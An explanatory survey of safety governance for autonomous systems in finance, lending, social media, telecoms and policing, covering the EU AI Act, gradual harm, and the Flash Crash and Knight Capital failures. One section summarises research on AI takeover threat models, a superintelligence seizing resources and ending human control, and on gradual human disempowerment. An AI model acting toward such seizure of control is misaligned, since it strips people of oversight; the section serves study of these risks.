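# Safety Governance of Autonomous Systems in Finance, Communications and Public Safety

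## What embedded autonomous systems are

An embedded autonomous system is software or a machine that acts within a working service without a person approving each action. Investment firms use such systems to trade securities, banks to decide on loans, social media companies to rank posts, telecoms operators to steer traffic and police forces to choose where to patrol. Nearly all the systems described here are software rather than robots. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes robots, which are physical machines that move, from AI, which can be entirely software. Safety governance is the set of laws, technical limits and working practices that people use to try to stop these systems doing harm. That harm can come in a single event, such as a market crash, or build up over many decisions that each look harmless.

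Whether a system is embedded matters as much as whether it is autonomous. Once a system is part of a service, its output directly affects people and other machines, and the organisation may no longer have staff who could do the work by hand. Testing the system in isolation is therefore of limited use to an operator. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of American research workshops, makes this point about assurance arguments, the reasoned cases that engineers build to show that a system is safe enough to use. Such an argument is useful only in its intended context, with the surroundings, faults and threats that its makers assumed. If a network changes, a controller that passed every earlier test may no longer be safe.

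### Degrees of autonomy

Topcu and colleagues describe autonomy as a capability that lets a system behave without direct control by a human operator. This description covers a wide range of systems. A system may handle all of the sensing, deciding and acting, or only part of it. It may run for a second or a month before anyone checks it. Its operator may allow it two possible actions or thousands, and it may follow fixed rules or revise them from new data. These properties vary independently. For example, a payment filter may only be able to approve or decline payments, yet run all night without anyone monitoring it. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, includes "varying levels of autonomy" in its definition of an AI system but sets no threshold above which a system counts as autonomous.

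Autonomy, as used here, does not depend on how sophisticated a system is. Software "decides" only in the sense that it selects one output among several. A three-line rule that blocks a payment without human review is more autonomous than a large language model whose drafts a lawyer reads before sending.

Three phrases, familiar from debates about military robots, describe positions on the scale. With a person in the loop, the system proposes an action, which happens only if the person approves it. With a person on the loop, the system acts by itself while someone watches and can intervene, so the action goes ahead if that person does nothing. With people out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can stop it in time.

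This scheme classifies particular actions, not products. A lender may let its software approve easy applications and send doubtful ones to staff, so the same model has people out of the loop for some decisions and in the loop for others. Speed also matters, because a supervisor watching a screen may be on the loop for a day's trading but out of it for any single trade, which is over before the screen refreshes. Adding a person does not always make a system safer. Topcu and colleagues warn that coordination between a system and its operator, including when the system hands over control, can itself introduce failures.

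An everyday case in *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) shows what being out of the loop is like. Colin Allen, a philosopher, drove from Texas to California without using a particular credit card until he was near the Pacific coast. The issuer's computer treated a purchase almost 2,000 miles from home, with no purchases along the way, as suspicious and flagged his account. One petrol station rejected the card, and the pump at the next directed him to the cashier. He phoned the company instead, and an employee listened to his explanation and removed the flag. A person corrected the machine, but only after its decision had taken effect and only because the customer called. Such correction is useful, but it is not the same as having someone on the loop.

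### Five running examples

- A trading algorithm takes in prices, the orders waiting on an exchange and the positions its owner already holds. It decides what to buy or sell, at what price and when, and sends the orders itself.
- A credit model takes in an applicant's income, debts and repayment history and estimates the chance of default. The lender's software compares the estimate with a cut-off, then approves, refuses or prices the loan, or passes the file to a member of staff.
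- The ranking system behind a social media feed takes in what each user has clicked, watched, skipped and shared. It predicts which posts will get a response, puts them in order and displays them.
- A network controller measures traffic, faults and signal strength across a telephone or data network. It selects routes, power levels or capacity and changes the settings of the equipment.
- A police prediction tool takes in past crime reports and arrests, and sometimes data about named people. It selects the places or people with the highest estimated risk and puts the list in front of the officers who plan patrols.

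The police forecasting tool fits the category less clearly, since an officer still has to read its list and act on it. It counts as an embedded autonomous system because nobody approves each forecast before it appears, and because a force that plans its patrols around the list has handed over part of the decision about where officers go.

### From machine ethics to software already at work

Philosophers took up such systems some years before legislators wrote general laws for them, and they first proposed building moral decision-making into the machines. Allen and colleagues described this work, called machine ethics, as an emerging field covering computers and robots. They opened with the example of driverless trains. London Underground first tested one in April 1964, and by 2006 computers were driving Central Line trains through stations with human drivers still in the cab. They suggested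 that if a computer had to select between tracks with people on both, the situation would be close to the philosophers' trolley problem.

Hundreds of engineers contribute to a modern machine, different companies build its parts, and possibly no one fully understands how the whole will respond to a new situation. Nobody would blame such a machine for harm it did not anticipate, any more than they would blame a toaster that catches fire, but that does not protect the people harmed. Allen and colleagues therefore argued that the system itself must be able to identify the harm its options might cause and choose among them accordingly. They called a system with that ability an artificial moral agent and set aside the question of whether it would be a genuine one. If engineers turned out to face clear limits in building such agents, they argued, people should rely less on autonomous systems and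 intervene more.

Wendell Wallach and Allen expanded the case in their book *Moral Machines* (2009). According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they divided the research into attempts to program ethical theories directly, attempts to produce good behaviour through learning or artificial evolution, and hybrids of the two. In "The Challenge of Moral Machines", published in Philosophy Now, Wallach thought that present-day harm to a number of people was most likely to come from the computer systems that control power grids, financial networks or lethal weapons, the first two of which are ordinary civilian infrastructure.

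In his 2011 *New York Times* essay *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen was sceptical about superhuman AI and pointed to machines that already operate with minimal human oversight. He made the point more sharply in an accompanying discussion with readers, hosted by the National Humanities Center. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh objected that moral judgement seems to need emotions, which robots lack, and that people should therefore stay in the loop. He also feared that machines would act more widely than people could control or evaluate. Allen asked why anyone expected people to stay in the loop when they were already out of it for systems with, at best, a rudimentary built-in morality. He added that with driverless goods deliveries, it would not be obvious who should be in the loop, and the market might drive out supervised systems because they cost more.

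That last argument is about money and applies directly to lending or network control, where paying an employee to check each decision is an expense that a competitor can avoid. An engineer in the same discussion, who had run a department for over thirty years, said more bluntly that company lawyers and public relations consultants would settle these questions, not engineers or philosophers. Allen agreed at least that the courts would work out liability first.

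Machine ethics also has difficulty with the five examples because the harm comes from many actions together. A program that evaluates each action separately, however carefully, may not flag any single post or patrol. Most practical governance has instead put duties on the people and firms involved with the machine.

### The instruments of governance

Six instruments recur in safety governance. A prohibition bans a use regardless of the safeguards the operator offers. Pre-release duties require the maker to test the system, document it and reduce its risks. Operating limits restrict what a running system may do, such as the size of an order it may send, and can halt it automatically. Human oversight gives a person the information and authority to correct or stop the system. Monitoring gathers evidence of how the system behaves in use through logs, audits and incident reports. Liability holds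 someone responsible for harm, which also gives firms a reason to prevent it.

### How the EU AI Act sorts systems

The AI Act combines several of these instruments but leaves compensation for victims largely to other laws. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which lawyers call the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it with effect from 27 July 2026. The Act's text, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers who put AI systems on the Union market, wherever those providers are established.

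The Act sorts systems by risk. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026, lists four levels: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties (such as chatbots), and the many remaining systems, which pose minimal or no risk and which the Act does not regulate. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have a separate chapter.

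A system is high-risk if it meets either of two tests. The first is that it is a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party safety assessment. The second is that it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. These include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. A provider whose system has a listed use can still argue that it poses no significant risk, but must document that assessment and register the system. Systems that profile individuals do not qualify for this exemption.

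The five examples land in quite different places.

The credit model is the clearest case because Annex III lists the evaluation of people's creditworthiness. The legal note *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains that the lender must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the model. The same Annex III entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so the software that flagged Allen's card would not be high-risk under it.

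How the Act treats the police tool depends on the tool's design. The Act prohibits using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It classifies other tools that assess a person's risk of offending as high-risk. A tool that ranks streets without assessing individuals fits neither description well, and its status is open to argument.

The network controller falls under Annex III's entry for critical digital infrastructure only if it is a "safety component". Under the European Union's amended definition, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the preamble, software intended solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation has no safety function, so a controller that only balances load would seem to fall outside the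 definition. But it could still qualify if its failure would endanger health, safety or property, and an operator whose controller could cut off emergency calls would be rash to ignore that.

Neither the trading algorithm nor the social media feed appears in Annex III. Financial regulation governs the algorithm. The amendment gives the European Commission the powers of a market surveillance authority over AI inside the largest platforms, but oversight starts with the risk assessments and audits already required of those platforms under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

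The Act thus classifies systems mainly by their use, and hardly at all by how much humans are involved in their decisions. It lists credit models as high-risk even if a bank employee signs every decision, but it does not list trading algorithms, even those that nobody supervises.

### The dates for high-risk duties

The main duties for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for systems under the product route from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The European Union said it delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time. According to European Parliament Research, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems by October 2026. The delay does not affect the original prohibitions, which have applied since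 2 February 2025, so police forces must already have stopped using any tool those prohibitions cover.

A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Only the first unit has to reach the market before that date, so a provider may go on selling the same model for years without coming under the Act. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reported objections to this rule while the amendment was still under negotiation. Laura Caroli, who had helped negotiate the original Act, warned that a hiring system released before December 2027 might stay outside it indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, saw an incentive to rush the riskiest systems to market.

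The final text kept the rule. For a private lender, its effect will depend largely on whether refitting a credit model to new data counts as a significant change of design, which is unclear. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including police forces, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

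## How small harms add up over time

Gradual harm, which builds up over many decisions, is harder to govern than acute harm, which comes from a single event, because most organisations investigate only when something goes visibly wrong. Engineers investigating an outage know which hour of logs to open, but there is no obvious place to start when a lender's software rejects creditworthy applicants slightly more often than it did two years ago.

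### Five routes from small errors to large harm

Small harms add up most simply when an operator applies a system with a low, steady error rate to a very large number of cases. Suppose a bank's fraud filter checks ten million payments a day, and the share it wrongly refuses rises from 1.0% to 1.1%. The bank now refuses another 10,000 legitimate payments every day, although the risk to any single payment has risen by only one in a thousand. Human clerks make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, but a single piece of software makes the same mistake everywhere. If that mistake depends on something lasting about a person, such as a short credit history, it will affect that person repeatedly.

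In a feedback loop, a system's actions change the data from which it later learns or decides. For example, a police force sends extra patrols to a district, the patrols record more offences there, the software raises the district's risk score, and the force sends more patrols. Researchers have also modelled this loop mathematically. In lending, when a model rejects a certain kind of applicant, the lender never finds out which of them would have repaid, so the next model lacks that data too. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes such loops from error cascades, in which one system's faulty output becomes another system's input and the error grows as it spreads. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) cites measured evidence of feedback from a study by Brady and colleagues, who found that people who received positive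 feedback for expressing moral outrage online were more likely to express it again. The study measured what people posted, which may differ from how angry they felt.

Correlated behaviour means that many systems act alike at the same moment because they share data, models or goals. For example, if several investment firms use similar trading software, a change in a shared signal can make all the programs sell at once, and the falling price prompts further selling. Each program may have stayed within its own limits, so no firm could have found the problem by testing its own software. The conditions for such a sudden crash build up slowly, as one firm after another adopts similar software. Lending can have a less dramatic version of this problem if most lenders buy the same credit model, because an applicant whom the model misjudges then has few other lenders to turn to.

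Drift is a slow change in a system's inputs, behaviour or use that makes its original tests a poor guide to how it performs now. For example, a lender might fit a model to borrowers in a stable economy. If rents then rise and more people take irregular work, the same income no longer implies the same ability to repay, and the model makes more errors even though its code has not changed. Use can also drift, as when staff start treating a score meant for sorting files as a reason to refuse a loan.

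The last route is growing dependence, which removes the human fallback. An operator automates a task, its staff get less practice, the experienced ones leave, and the operator stops training replacements. A fault that people would once have handled by hand then stops the service. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that skills can start to decline before the software is ready. Once people expect software to take over a task, firms and workers have less reason to invest in the skill, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more likely. The paper calls this anticipatory disinvestment and argues for it from incentives, but does not measure it.

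These routes reinforce each other. Drift raises a system's error rate, and repetition multiplies the errors. After years of depending on the system, the people who would have spotted them may be gone.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh proposes an accumulative hypothesis about existential risk from AI, the possibility of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could not recover. In this hypothesis, smaller disruptions from many AI systems build up and interact. Markets and institutions gradually lose their capacity to absorb shocks, until a triggering event brings irreversible collapse. Writers on AI have usually imagined a decisive catastrophe instead, in which one superintelligent system pursues some goal, takes the resources it needs and abruptly ends human control.

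Under the decisive hypothesis, a single system reaches nearly every part of society and its influence accelerates in one direction. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many systems each disrupt one part of society, the effects spread only along certain connections, and damage builds where those disruptions meet.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a scenario set in 2040. Manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, unemployment and rights violations have already worn down public trust when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Blackouts lead to market crashes and then to unrest, which years of disinformation have made harder to calm. This thought experiment makes the causal chain easier to follow but gives no estimate of its likelihood.

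Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. But the world economy survived the pandemic, so it is better evidence that shocks travel fast than that their damage is irreversible. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh treats this complexity as a reason to build better monitoring, with thresholds and early warning signals, and concedes that such monitoring needs significant development.

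Her account is useful for finance or telecoms even to a reader who doubts that accumulated harms could become existential, and she allows a weaker version about catastrophic risk. She favors central control of the most advanced AI for decisive risks. For accumulative risks, she favors a network of bodies that each watch a sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators track risk across banks.

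### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe how harm could accumulate without a triggering event. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. If AI takes over the work, that dependence weakens. Deliberate steering weakens too, because a strike has little force when nobody needs the workers.

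Competition drives the process because a firm that insists on strict human oversight falls behind one that does not. Allen made a similar argument about supervised machines costing more. Each AI system can do what its owner asked, without seeking power or disobeying anyone, while people as a whole lose influence over the result. In the worst case, they lose so much influence that they can no longer secure basic necessities.

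If the economy stopped paying workers, the state could act as a check by redistributing the gains, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would move the burden elsewhere. Citizens would depend entirely on a government that lived off taxes on AI profits, paid them an income and no longer depended on them.

This is an argument about incentives, and its authors present little evidence that the process has begun. By their own figures, labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. They propose metrics including AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. The concept is still loosely defined, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework to define it even within the narrower field of military AI.

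Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out feedback that slows a trend down. In their scenarios society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas history suggests that people would organise, resist and sometimes reverse course. This criticism is slightly too strong, because Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path allows for local recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process. But neither account works out when opposition would succeed. That matters a great deal for ordinary services, where complaints, lawsuits and lost customers do correct many systems, but only if somebody notices the harm.

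### Why slow harm escapes notice

Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for the habit of underestimating harms that depend on a history of use. It occurs when safety work focuses on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. They write mainly about chatbots and draw on research into social media, though their definition also covers institutions that make repeated decisions with AI. They argue that it is wrong to infer that a system is safe for years of use because nobody found an unacceptable answer in a sample of its outputs. They do not claim that slow harms are worse than existential ones.

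They give three reasons for the neglect: salience, attribution and measurement. Salience matters because some harms attract more attention than others. A dangerous answer from a chatbot can be shown in a report as a screenshot, but a user's slowly growing reliance on it can't. Governments may share this bias. *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?*, an article in TechTarget, observes that it took a cybersecurity scare to produce an American executive order on early government access to advanced models, while fairness and effects on workers received far less urgent attention. This is a journalist's interpretation, though a plausible one.

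Slow harms are hard to attribute because they have several causes. If a person becomes more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may have contributed, or the person may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both. Similarly, if loan refusals rise in a town after a lender changes its model and a factory closes, either change or both could be responsible.

A test of single outputs has a clear pass mark, but for a study of change over time, someone has to choose an outcome, a baseline, a duration and a size of change that matters. Even then, the study can require a very large number of cases.

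### How many cases it takes to detect a small change

Suppose an operator wants to know whether an update has raised its system's error rate from 1.0% to 1.1%. It compares a group of cases from before the update with an equal group from after it. By convention, analysts accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the 5% significance level) and ask for an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). The standard approximation for the number of cases in each group is:

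n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old error rate, 0.010, and p₂ is the new one, 0.011. The normal-distribution values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a two-sided test at the 5% level and to 80% power. The term in square brackets reflects how much the results vary by chance, and equals 0.0099 + 0.010879 = 0.020779. Dividing it by the squared difference, 0.001², gives 20,779. Multiplying that by (1.96 + 0.84)², or 7.84, gives about 163,000 cases in each group, or 326,000 in total.

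Suppose an update raises a system's error rate from 1% to 1.1%. An operator who checks 163,000 cases from before the update and 163,000 from after it should expect about 1,630 errors in the first group and 1,793 in the second. Chance alone typically shifts the gap between the two counts by about 58, so a gap of 163 usually stands out. Detecting a small difference takes many cases because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. A rise from 1% to 2% would need only about 2,300 cases in each group.

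A small lender that decides 2,000 applications a year would expect 20 errors in the year before the change and 22 in the year after. Its chance of detecting the rise from those two years is about 6%, only slightly above the false alarm rate, and it would need around 80 years to fill one group. An applicant sees only one decision and can learn nothing about the error rate. A platform that makes ten million decisions a day fills a group in under half an hour. Those able to detect gradual harm are therefore mostly the largest operators, or a regulator or software supplier that can pool the records of many small ones.

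Even this calculation is optimistic, because it treats cases as independent, and clustered errors usually raise the required number. It also assumes somebody knows which decisions were wrong. A lender can see which borrowers defaulted but not whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### Objections and replies

Not every change is a harm. People often seek advice because they want to change, and a lender that starts refusing more applicants may have become more prudent. Li and colleagues themselves cite research in which users of AI companions felt less lonely, at least momentarily, after using them over a week. Relying on a system is not in itself a harm either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with language models, treats deference as a problem only when it has bad effects, such as a distorted view of reality. Li and colleagues accept this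 point but say an assessor must specify the adverse outcome and then test whether it is connected with use of the system. That is reasonable for wrongful loan refusals but much harder for a news feed, because people disagree about what a worse outcome would be.

Time trends do not prove cause, as a trial by Fang and colleagues illustrates. The trial assigned people to different chatbot modes and types of conversation for four weeks. According to Li and colleagues' summary of the updated results, those assignments had no significant effects. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but those already struggling may have chosen to use it most. A three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues reported that repeated use of a sycophantic chatbot, one that agrees too readily, affected how people sought advice and how satisfying they found real-world social contact. Li and colleagues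 apply that result only to the response styles and people studied. Operators of embedded systems are often better placed than these researchers to identify causes, because they can run the old and new versions side by side on randomly chosen cases.

Averages can also hide opposite effects. Beyens and colleagues found that social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some adolescents, worse for others and little or no difference for the rest. In the error-rate example, the average also reaches 1.1% if the error rate triples to 3% for 5% of customers and stays the same for everyone else. An analyst who knew to examine that 5% would need fewer than 800 of its cases from each period to detect the increase. But testing twenty groups at the 5% level would produce about one false alarm on average, even if nothing had changed. Subgroup analysis therefore helps most when the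 operator decides in advance which groups to check.

Another objection is that long studies are expensive and delay useful products. Li and colleagues would match the evidence required to the use, so a tool for one isolated task would need less study than a permanent personal adviser. They would also try reversible safeguards while better evidence comes in. Policymakers face the same choice on a larger scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma": acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

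The measured findings here are narrow, covering only what people post, how their well-being varies and how they respond to a few weeks with a chatbot. The detection figure comes from a calculation. Accumulative existential risk, gradual disempowerment and trajectory neglect are arguments, and no study has measured any of their causal chains from start to finish.

### How experts rank slow and systemic risks

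In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 papers and concluded that society-wide risks from AI tend to be cumulative rather than sudden and rarely have a single source. They recorded the literature's claims without judging how plausible they were, and listed their 13 categories of risk alphabetically rather than ranking them.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what others wrote. The study ran from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. For each risk in their own field, participants spread 100 points across five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, looking five years ahead.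 Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

Assuming no new safeguards, the panel gave the highest average severity to dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. The averages ran from 3.49 down to 3.44 on a five-point scale, so their order means very little. Competitive pressure and concentration of power work slowly and across whole systems, so the experts do not seem to have discounted slow risks in general. But overreliance and unsafe use, the category closest to the dependence route, came 20th of 24 by severity and 8th when all the experts picked their three greatest concerns. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a security disaster may be easier to picture on their severity scale than a gradual social change. A five-year horizon probably lowers the ranking of slow harms further.

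The World Economic Forum's latest annual risk survey asked over 1,300 respondents about 33 global risks. Arab News' *Geoeconomic confrontation tops global risks in 2026* (2026) reports that adverse outcomes of AI ranked 30th for severity over the next two years and 5th over the next ten. No other risk rose as far. The respondents evidently expect the worst of the harm later, but the category includes both sudden and gradual outcomes, so we cannot tell from its rise which kind they fear.

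A survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts has a similar limit. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group invited nearly 20,000 researchers in December 2024, received replies from 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after exclusions. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Because one question covered both outcomes, a researcher who feared a sudden takeover could have given the same answer as one who feared a slow loss of influence.

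## Trading algorithms

Some of the clearest evidence on acute and gradual harm comes from financial markets, because exchanges record every order and regulators can obtain the records. Until the 1990s and early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks handled most transactions. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, describe today's markets in shares, futures, government bonds and currencies as almost entirely electronic.

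### How a trading algorithm places orders

A trading algorithm reads the order book, the exchange's list of unfilled offers to buy and sell at each price. It also uses the orders it has already sent and outside signals, such as the price of a related security. It then sends the exchange a short electronic message. The basic message is a limit order, which specifies a security, a quantity, whether to buy or sell, and the worst price the trader will accept. The order trades immediately if someone has already offered a matching price. Otherwise it waits in the book until another trader accepts it or the sender cancels it.

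An execution algorithm carries out a decision that a person has already made, usually by splitting one large "parent" order into many small "child" orders so that the trade moves the price less. A market-making algorithm offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference, called the spread. An arbitrage algorithm looks for two prices that should match but do not, then buys the cheaper asset and sells the more expensive one. High-frequency trading firms do market making and arbitrage very quickly and usually hold each position only briefly.

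An exchange handles the messages for each security one at a time. Its outer computers check each message, a sequencer puts the messages in a single queue, and a matching engine pairs buyers with sellers. Orders with the best price trade first, and among orders at the same price, the earliest to arrive trades first. A firm can therefore gain by being even slightly faster than its rivals, and firms have paid for microwave links between cities and for space beside the exchanges' computers.

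Aquilina and colleagues found that the winner of a typical race to trade on the London Stock Exchange beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person takes around a quarter of a second to react to a signal, at least 25,000 times as long. A firm that asked an employee to approve each order would lose every race. People can still approve the parent order, choose the algorithm, set its limits and watch the results. They did some of these things in both of the failures described next.

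### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in about half an hour. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated together and published their *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) carries an edited version of the summary, which gives the sequence of events almost minute by minute.

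By 2.30 p.m. in New York, after a day of worry about European government debt, the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5% and buyers were already scarce. The regulators looked closely at the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Standing offers to buy it had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2.32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a further fall. It used an execution algorithm set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of this size, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

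High-frequency traders were probably the first buyers, and they built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2.41 and 2.44 they sold about 2,000 of these, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in all. The fund's algorithm responded to the extra volume by selling faster. This was a feedback loop, because the algorithm's own sales had helped cause the extra volume. The E-mini's price fell by about 3% in four minutes.

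Trading volume was a poor guide to how much selling the market could absorb. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 p.m., high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. An algorithm set to sell 9% of trading volume would respond to that activity by selling roughly 2,400 more contracts. Offers to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

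Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. Buyers came back and the price stabilised. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause gave traders time to supply the missing liquidity, meaning offers to trade near the current price.

Many individual shares went on falling. At around 2.45, the plunge in the index triggered many of the automatic pauses that trading firms had built into their systems. Staff then had to work out whether their data were wrong, how much they had lost and whether the exchanges would cancel trades. Some firms offered worse prices, and a significant number withdrew from the market. Customers' orders to sell at any available price were matched with placeholder quotes that market makers had never expected anyone to accept, some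 as low as one cent. Some purchases went through at $100,000 a share. Between 2.40 and 3.00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their 2.40 prices, and the exchanges later cancelled them. However, over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their 2.40 price.

The withdrawal was correlated behaviour caused by a safety measure. A firm is prudent to stop trading when prices look absurd. The regulators concluded that one firm's withdrawal may do little harm, but many at once can produce a liquidity crisis.

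CME Group objected to the attention the regulators gave the fund's order, describing it as a legitimate hedge that made up only 1.3% of the day's 5.7 million contracts. The whole day's volume seems the wrong comparison, though, because the order was about one and a half times as large as all the buy offers standing two minutes before it began.

The role of high-frequency traders in the crash is also disputed. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the records of more than 15,000 accounts that traded the E-mini on 6 May and the three days before. Among accounts that bought and sold all day while holding few contracts, they classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. This group never held more than about 4,000 contracts, even during the crash, and the relationship between its holdings and prices did not change as prices fell. To absorb 75,000 contracts, it would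 have had to trade in a completely different way. A 2014 draft by Kirilenko and colleagues stated more directly that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of slower participants.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in American listed shares, lost over $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012 because of a fault entirely within the firm. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces the fault back nine years.

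Knight's order router, a program that split parent orders into child orders and sent them to exchanges, contained a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code on its servers. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg from sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code but did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

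In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for the New York Stock Exchange's new program for small investors. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

From about 8 a.m. on the day of the launch, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

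When the market opened at 9.30, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting activated the old function. Because that function no longer had a working counter, it kept sending child orders after the customers' orders had been filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. In 37 of those stocks, Knight accounted for over half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

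Knight's staff were supervising the system throughout, and senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts when the market opened. But their monitoring screen raised no alarms, did not show account limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to any control that could stop orders. Staff tried to diagnose the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and those servers then began running Power Peg too.

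After about 45 minutes, Knight had bought roughly $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It eventually lost about $10 million for every minute the fault lasted.

The cause of Knight's sudden loss had built up gradually, as the firm left in place code it should have removed and failed to test a change. The SEC pointed out that preventing the loss would have taken little. A second technician could have spotted the missed server, and a retest in 2005 could have exposed the broken counter. Knight had also had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault without considering whether its other systems could send bad orders.

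Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under a 2010 rule that requires brokers with direct market access to control the risks of that access. The penalty was far smaller than the trading loss. Knight already had a strong financial reason to prevent such a failure, so a larger fine seems unlikely to have made the difference, but a limit that automatically blocked further orders probably would have.

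### The price of being microseconds late

Latency arbitrage is profiting from reacting first to information that everyone can see. Suppose a market maker is offering shares at £10.00 when a related futures price jumps in Chicago, making the shares worth £10.01. Fast traders rush to buy at the old price while the market maker rushes to cancel the offer. Even if they all see the news at the same time and have identical equipment, the exchange processes one message first. If a buyer wins, the market maker loses a penny a share. To recover such losses, it charges all investors a slightly wider spread.

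Ordinary market data don't show these races because they include only messages that changed the order book, which leaves out attempts that arrived too late. Aquilina and colleagues obtained the complete message traffic from the London Stock Exchange, including the exchange's replies to failed attempts. Their data contained about 2.2 billion messages and covered the companies in the FTSE 350 index over 43 trading days in 2015.

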